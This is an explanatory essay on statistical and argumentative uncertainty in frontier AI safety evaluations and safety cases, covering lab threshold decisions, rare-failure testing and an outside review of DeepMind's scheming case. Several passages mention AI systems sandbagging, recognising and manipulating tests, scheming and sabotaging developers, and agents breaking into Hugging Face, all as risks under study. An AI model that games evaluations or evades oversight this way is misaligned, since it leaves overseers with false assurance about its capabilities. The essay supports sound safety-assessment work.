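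In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which are stricter measures against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't determined that the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was far enough below it. According to a passage of the announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the risks, though it had done so for every earlier model. It did rule them out for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released without the new protections. Anthropic could later remove the protections from Opus 4 if further study showed that the model was below the threshold.

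Such doubt has since become normal. Announcing version 3.0 of the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. A precautionary rule can therefore guide what one developer does without convincing others that the danger is real.

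The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

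The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 relies more on arguments than on limits. For each dangerous ability, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do, and it concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. The thresholds also differ in how much certainty they require. The threshold for AI systems that might sabotage their developers applies once such sabotage is "plausible". The threshold for automated research applies only if Anthropic determines that its models have met it, so an inconclusive assessment wouldn't trigger it.

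OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release if a model reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development if it reaches "Critical". When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in August 2026, it applied stricter controls without waiting for a firm finding. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of it as an agent.

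These precautions added expense and delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the separate incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and many Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. If Astra had turned out to be well below the threshold, much of this expense and delay would have been due to false rejection. By September 1, OpenAI believed that Astra had met the threshold.

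In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned early-warning tests that would flag a model before it reached a critical level, with a margin for progress between rounds of testing. This margin covers future improvement as well as measurement error, so it needs to be wider than a guard band based on the standard error alone.

In the Opus 4 and Astra cases, Anthropic and OpenAI counted doubt against the model, as guarded acceptance would. But neither announcement gave a probability that the model had crossed the threshold, or the probability below which the company would rule that out. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company applies the same standard to its next model, when the safeguards may cost more.

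Anthropic reasonably objects to fixing its tests in advance, because its best tests change often and a preset test may miss new dangers or be too cautious. A developer could still follow ILAC's advice and choose its tests later. For example, it could commit to treating a threshold as crossed unless it estimates the probability of that to be below 5%. The estimate would rely heavily on judgment, but the company would have committed to a standard before it knew the result.

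### Failures that should almost never happen

Some safety limits concern failures that must be very rare, such as a filter letting through a request for help with a biological weapon. A test may find no failures, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the system never fails.

A better method is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean test surprising. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

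(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If a filter blocks all of 300 dangerous requests, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than 1%. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

False rejection is a serious problem in such tests. A filter that misses 1 request in 30,000 has a third of the miss rate the limit allows, but it would pass 30,000 trials without a miss only 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a filter would have to miss no more than about 1 request in 600,000.

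In 1993, two papers on software for aircraft and other critical systems argued that testing alone can't demonstrate extreme reliability. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered requirements such as one failure in a billion hours of operation. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then watches a system run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

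*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor can therefore give only even odds of another 1,000 without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini examined other evidence, such as experience with similar systems and the quality of the development process, and concluded that it couldn't make up so large a gap.

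Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion and examined whether testing safeguards separately could reduce the number of trials needed. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attacks, both fail together only once in 10,000, and 300 trials of each without a failure would be enough to support the individual rates. But testers would also have to show that the failures are independent. The direct way to do that is to observe how often both safeguards fail at once, which takes about as many trials as testing the whole system. This is a realistic problem for AI because a disguised request that gets past a model may also get past the filter that checks its output. If the model fails once in 100 attacks and the filter misses one in five of those failures, the combined failure rate is 1 in 500.

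AI evaluators have one advantage over engineers who test aircraft software. They can run many copies of a model at once, and a short exchange costs little, so 30,000 trials may be practical, but a billion trials or 30,000 long agent tasks usually won't be. For the rarest and worst failures, developers therefore also need other evidence, which they can combine with test results in a safety case.

Extra trials are also less useful if they repeat one another or don't resemble real use. An evaluator who writes 300 requests and rewords each one 100 times has 30,000 trials. But if the filter always treats all versions of a request alike, a clean result supports an upper bound of only 1%, rather than 1 in 10,000. Even 30,000 unrelated requests support the lower bound only for the kinds of requests tested. Suppose 1 real request in 50,000 uses an unusual code that the filter misses half the time.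 The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, well within the bound, but an attacker who finds the code and always uses it succeeds half the time.

Anthropic's policy also raises the possibility that AI systems will increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, no number of trials without misbehaviour can establish an upper limit on how often it misbehaves in use.

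Choosing trials that differ from ordinary use can help if the evaluator knows how they differ. Suppose only 1 request in 1,000 concerns dangerous biology, and no other request can cause the failure. Then 300 clean trials on dangerous requests support a claim that the overall failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The same number of clean trials on ordinary requests would support a limit of only 1 in 100. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the other 999 requests can't cause the failure.

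### When a rough bound is enough

An evaluator can often settle a comparison without these refinements. By the crude bound, the standard error for 200 independent tasks is at most 3.5 points. If wrongly calling a system safe is 20 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, the guard band is then at most about 6 points. If the evaluator also believes that systematic errors can't lower the score by more than 10 points, any score below 49% is safely under the 65% limit. If the tasks might be 20 problems in ten versions each, the band grows to about 19 points and the score must be below 36%.

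When a missed danger is worse than needless safeguards, it takes less evidence to justify safeguards than to justify going without them. A score above the 65% threshold is enough to call for safeguards, even with random error, unless the evaluator has good prior evidence that the model is weaker than it looks. More analysis is justified only if there is reason to think that the test overstates the model's ability.

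For rare failures, even a very small test can be decisive. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 and the system fails once in its first 100 trials, it almost certainly exceeds the limit, because a system that met the limit would fail within 100 trials only about 1% of the time. The developer can start fixing the system without calculating an uncertainty interval.

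## Stating confidence in a safety case

Anyone who relies on a safety case to decide whether to deploy a system needs to know how likely the case's main claim is to be true. Safety engineers disagree about whether anyone can usefully quantify that likelihood.

### Claims, subclaims and evidence

A safety case breaks a top claim into subclaims, and breaks those down further until evidence can support each one directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two main subclaims are that the system wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

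Part of the argument about novel attacks is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three further subclaims support this: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff then update the safety case within five days, and the developer takes the system offline within one more day. The steps add up to seven days only if no time passes between them. Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which the author states such a condition as a "side-claim".

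Reviewers then look for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any part of the argument. For example, the evidence for the last step might be a successful test of the shutdown procedure. Signs that staff would ignore the procedure under commercial pressure would be a defeater, because the test would no longer represent real conditions. Barrett and colleagues invented these details to illustrate the method.

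A claim can also contain a probability. "This filter misses at most 1 dangerous request in 10,000" describes how often the filter fails, while an assessor's 95% confidence in that claim describes how likely it is to be true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been wrong in one out of 20 such predictions. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and would do so even if the forecast were itself a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a probability inside the claim "internal" and the assessor's confidence in the claim "external".

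A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim. In the earlier example of 124 successes in 200 tasks, the total uncertainty was about 6 points once the developer included its judgment of systematic errors. The developer could be only about 69% confident that the true success rate was below 65%, but about 98% confident that it was below 75%.

Both probabilities affect the overall risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

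overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong),

where *P* is the confidence in the argument. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. An assessor is 95% confident in the argument, and thinks the chance is 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer improved the system until the case supported a figure of 1 in a million, the overall risk would hardly change. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% would cut it to about 1 in 9,000. A decision maker who read only the figure inside the claim would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

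### Two simple rules for combining confidence

If a claim follows from several subclaims that must all be true, an assessor can calculate confidence in the claim from confidence in each subclaim. The product rule assumes that the subclaims are independent, and multiplies:

confidence(claim) = confidence(A) × confidence(B) × confidence(C).

The other rule, the sum of doubts, doesn't need independence. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. The argument fails if at least one subclaim is false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

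doubt(claim) ≤ doubt(A) + doubt(B) + doubt(C).

The total doubt equals the sum of the doubts about the subclaims when no two subclaims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that this holds when the doubts are independent, but two independent subclaims can both be false, so the sum slightly overstates the total.

Barrett and colleagues assign illustrative confidences of 48% to detection, 81% to revision and 56% to shutdown. Multiplying these gives 22%, or about 20% once they include the side-claim that no time passes between the steps. The corresponding doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to more than 100%, so summing the doubts gives a lower bound of zero on the overall confidence.

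They then asked how good each component would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. The fragment has seven components: the evidence for each of the three subclaims, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and the side-claim about lost time. If all seven have the same confidence *p*, the product rule requires

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927,

and the sum of doubts requires

7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.9929.

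Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult to reach for any component, because people understand frontier AI systems so poorly. The fragment is also only a small part of a full case. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%.

The low results come partly from the rules. Every extra uncertain component lowers the total, so a thorough case scores lower than a careless one. An author who writes down the condition about lost time gets a lower figure than one who leaves it out, although the condition matters equally in both cases. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce.

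The component figures are also subjective. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives estimates and then revises them. Barrett and colleagues propose a version that replaces the experts with language models, and they argue that other people could then reproduce the figures. That would make it easier to check how a developer got its numbers, but a panel of models can repeat the same wrong answer.

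### The case against a number

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested twelve published techniques at NASA's Langley Research Center. They tried to reproduce each technique's own example, then changed the example to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer. Nine of the twelve did. Of the other three, two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that didn't allow a fair test.

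One technique rates how sufficient the evidence is for the elimination or control of each hazard, then averages the ratings. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs support the elimination of 20 of them, each with a rating of 0.8, and other evidence gives the last hazard a rating of 0.815. The overall rating is

(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801.

Now suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that the proof doesn't show what it should. The rating for that hazard falls to 0.05, and the overall rating becomes

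(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765.

The argument still meets the technique's standard for acceptability, even though there is almost no evidence that the developer has dealt with one of the hazards. An analyst who relied on the result might not investigate the failed proof.

Another technique includes the assessor's trust in the list of hazards as an input. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that trust from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third technique uses four questions to judge a hazard log, including whether somebody independent checked it and whether the file has information on the staff's competence. Because the second of these questions is only about whether the information exists, two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get the top rating.

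Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical support, and it was weak. In an experiment on one of them, 31 master's students gave ratings that typically differed from the technique's output by about one step on a five-step scale, and from their own earlier ratings of the same argument by about as much. The researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it. In a survey about the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but their agreement isn't evidence that it does. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the people who propose such techniques. They want to know whether different assessors get similar results, and whether systems given higher confidence ratings go on to have fewer accidents. They note that repeatability isn't enough, since a technique that always gave "medium confidence"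 would be perfectly repeatable. Consistent ratings from a panel of language models wouldn't be enough either.

Practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used such methods on a real system. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, and 12 had used defeaters. One participant's company, which had written a safety case for each release of its product, found about 25 new problems when it first searched systematically for doubts, and about a dozen of them were hard to fix.

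The participants gave reasons for distrusting numbers. Some said "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering will trust this one. Another asked how he would defend a figure of 86% to a regulator. Others doubted that experts could turn what they know about a process into a probability, or asked whether 0.82 was enough to deploy a system.

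Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks, and most participants were judging methods they had never used on a real system. The interviews therefore show why engineers avoid numbers but can't establish whether the numbers are wrong. Participants also complained that the qualitative alternative, searching for defeaters, has no clear stopping point. When the search turns up few doubts, it is hard to tell whether the system is good or the search was too short.

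### Rules that depend on how the subclaims relate

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. They write that both rules treat all arguments alike, although authors divide claims into subclaims for different reasons. In their new method, the formula depends on how the subclaims relate. The table shows the method applied to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

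| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 − sum of doubts | at least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | product | 61% |
| Each step builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible situations | average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and they remove the same doubts | highest of the three | 90% |
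| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence in the second and third steps if the earlier ones succeed. The doubt falls from 45% in the top row to 0.3% in the bottom row, a factor of 150. An assessor's view of how the argument works can therefore matter far more than whether they assign a subclaim 85% or 90% confidence.

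The new method is most generous when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. Testing leaves a doubt of 5%. If the two methods fail independently, static analysis removes 90% of that remaining doubt, leaving

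0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence in the side-claim that the methods really are different and independent enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.55%.

This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right if the assessor trusts the testing. Bloomfield and Rushby take it as a sign that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But their multiplication treats the claim as having no support at all if the methods turn out not to be independent, when testing would still support it at 95%. Allowing for that gives

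0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

The 99.5% can also be too high, even with independent methods. Suppose the assessor was already 80% confident before seeing either result, because the programmers are good. Both the 95% and the 90% then include that starting confidence, and combining them counts it twice. In odds, the two results are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, and the starting confidence is 4 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the combined odds are 19 × 9 / 4, or about 43 to 1, which is a confidence of 97.7%. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% in Bloomfield and Rushby's answer.

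Independence is a particular problem for claims about what an AI model can't do. A developer might support such a claim with low scores on automated tests and with a study in which experts tried to use the model for attacks. If the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, both kinds of evidence could be misleading for the same reason, and the study would add little to the test scores.

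The new formulas don't change the 22% result for the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the claim and concluded that each step builds on the one before. The subclaims already describe each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, so the correct calculation is the same product as before.

Bloomfield and Rushby say Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't undermine their method, mainly because assessors calculate confidence last. Assessors first search for defeaters and resolve them, then check that the evidence is good enough and that each claim follows from its subclaims. In the example with 21 hazards, nobody would accept a subclaim rated 0.05 as true, so the assessment would stop there. In the example about the hazard list, their formula multiplies by trust in the list, so confidence in safety falls from 89.9% to 0.09% when trust falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

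Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to the objection that an average depends on how the author divides up the subclaims. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign.

Their reply works when the assessor knows that the evidence is bad. They concede that their averaging formula, like most others, would barely react to one weak subclaim among many, so the protection comes from the earlier checks. If reviewers don't notice the mistaken proof, the calculated confidence will be too high. The average also doesn't suit every claim. In another of their examples, the confidence for three sets of hazards is 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives a weighted average of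 90.5%. That is the chance of coping with whichever one of the three arises. If the claim is that the developer has controlled all three, the confidence is only 68%, assuming they are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby support their formulas with derivations and worked examples rather than the kind of trials Graydon and Holloway asked for. They present the numbers as a supplement to logical checks and the search for doubts, useful mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering.

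Practitioners also worry about the extra work, which 13 of the 19 interviewees named as a barrier. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that, for a case with about 350 elements, this work would take 13 hours with Certus, Diemert and Weber's own method, 14 with a method based on Bayesian networks and 26 with one based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which tracks belief and uncertainty separately. The paper doesn't give an estimate for Bloomfield and Rushby's method.

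Diemert and Weber estimated these figures with a model rather than by timing anyone. They assumed that each judgment about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours, and that software defaults handle most of the rest. Five minutes is very little time to decide whether a set of test tasks resembles real attacks. At an hour for each piece of evidence, Certus would take about 134 hours. That is still much less work than writing and reviewing a safety case, so the effort required is a weaker objection than the quality of the judgments.

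### An outside review of a published safety case

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind says a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic awareness of its own situation to do this. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

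In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers spent three months applying Assurance 2.0 to this case, about four person-months of work in total. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for its unusually explicit argument, but found important gaps. For example, DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or made clear whether it had used the case to decide on deployment.

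The reviewers judged the evidence by how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. High confidence in a claim can hide weak evidence for it. In an example with invented figures, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a program that passes its tests is 99.5% likely to be correct. But it was 98.5% likely to be correct before testing, and a third of incorrect programs would have passed too.

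The reviewers found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks such stealth in real use, which is the claim that matters for deployment. They found the same pattern for situational awareness. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, and the deployed system might have tools or accumulated context that the tests left out.

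They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to two failures that involved no stealth: a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a single disastrous change, but not that a model could cause such harm on purpose without stealth. If the premise is wrong, better tests of stealth and awareness won't fix the argument.

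The reviewers gave no numerical confidence for any of this. They explain that the probabilities would have been highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlapped, and that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the process valuable but the outputs "not directly useful". The team also didn't assess confidence in the top claim, because the case still had unresolved defeaters. DeepMind had listed some of these defeaters itself but hadn't estimated the risk from them or explained why that risk was acceptable.

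### A number, a list of doubts, or both

The DeepMind review shows that a list of doubts can be useful without a number. The developer can see from it what to fix, and a reader can see why the evidence falls short. Any probability for the top claim would have been less useful at that stage.

Once the developer has dealt with the serious doubts, somebody still has to decide whether the remaining ones are small enough together, and a list of them isn't enough to decide this. Bloomfield and Rushby already add up minor doubts roughly when they advise that 10 might be acceptable but not 100. Anyone who approves a deployment accepts some minimum confidence, whether or not they state it. That minimum is 95.2% for the earlier 20-to-1 ratio of losses. As Jeffrey argued, readers with other ratios need a probability to compare with their own minimum.

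A confidence figure is also a poor guide when it is reported without the doubts behind it. Suppose a claim about an AI system rests on two lines of evidence, with confidence of 95% and 90%, and the assessor had no prior reason to believe the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give a combined confidence of 99.5% if the lines are independent, and 95% if the second removes none of the doubt left by the first. If the required minimum is 95.2%, the decision depends on whether the lines are independent. A decision maker who is given only the 99.5% figure can't see that and won't know to ask about it.

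The two also work together when a developer decides what to improve. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in detection from 48% to 95% would raise the product of the three subclaims from 22% to 43%. Raising confidence in shutdown to 95% instead would bring the product to 37%, and doing the same for revision would bring it to only 26%. If the separate figures are roughly right, this comparison shows where to work first, even if nobody trusts the 22%.

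A single probability also can't distinguish too little evidence from conflicting evidence. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) propose recording belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. With their formula and its usual settings, three observations in favour of a claim and none against give a belief of 0.6, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. Thirty-one in favour and seven against also give 80%, but with a disbelief of 0.175 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The difference matters if the developer can wait for more evidence, because it would probably learn much more from that evidence in the first case. A list of doubts would make the difference clear without the extra notation.

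A safety case should therefore start with the unresolved doubts, then say which parts of the argument are weakest, and then give the developer's confidence in the top claim along with the assumptions that most affect it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues advise reviewers to ask for the confidence or at least the weakest parts, and ideally to form their own view of the weakest parts before reading the developer's. The developer should not give a confidence number until it has dealt with any serious doubts. OpenAI, which in September 2026 still described safety cases as a goal to build towards, could adopt this format from the start.

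For the worst harms, a confidence figure is more useful for rejecting a safety case than for approving one. If a missed danger is 10,000 times as bad as needless safeguards, the required confidence is 99.99%. A calculated confidence of 90% is clearly too low, but even a calculated 99.99% is only a weak reason to rely on the argument, because no assessor can reliably tell 99.99% from 99.9% by judgment. The developer may do better to limit the damage if the argument is wrong, for instance by releasing the system to a small group first. In the earlier example, where the overall risk was 1 in 2,000, reducing the risk under a wrong argument from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would cut the overall risk to about 1 in 17,000 without changing the confidence in the argument.
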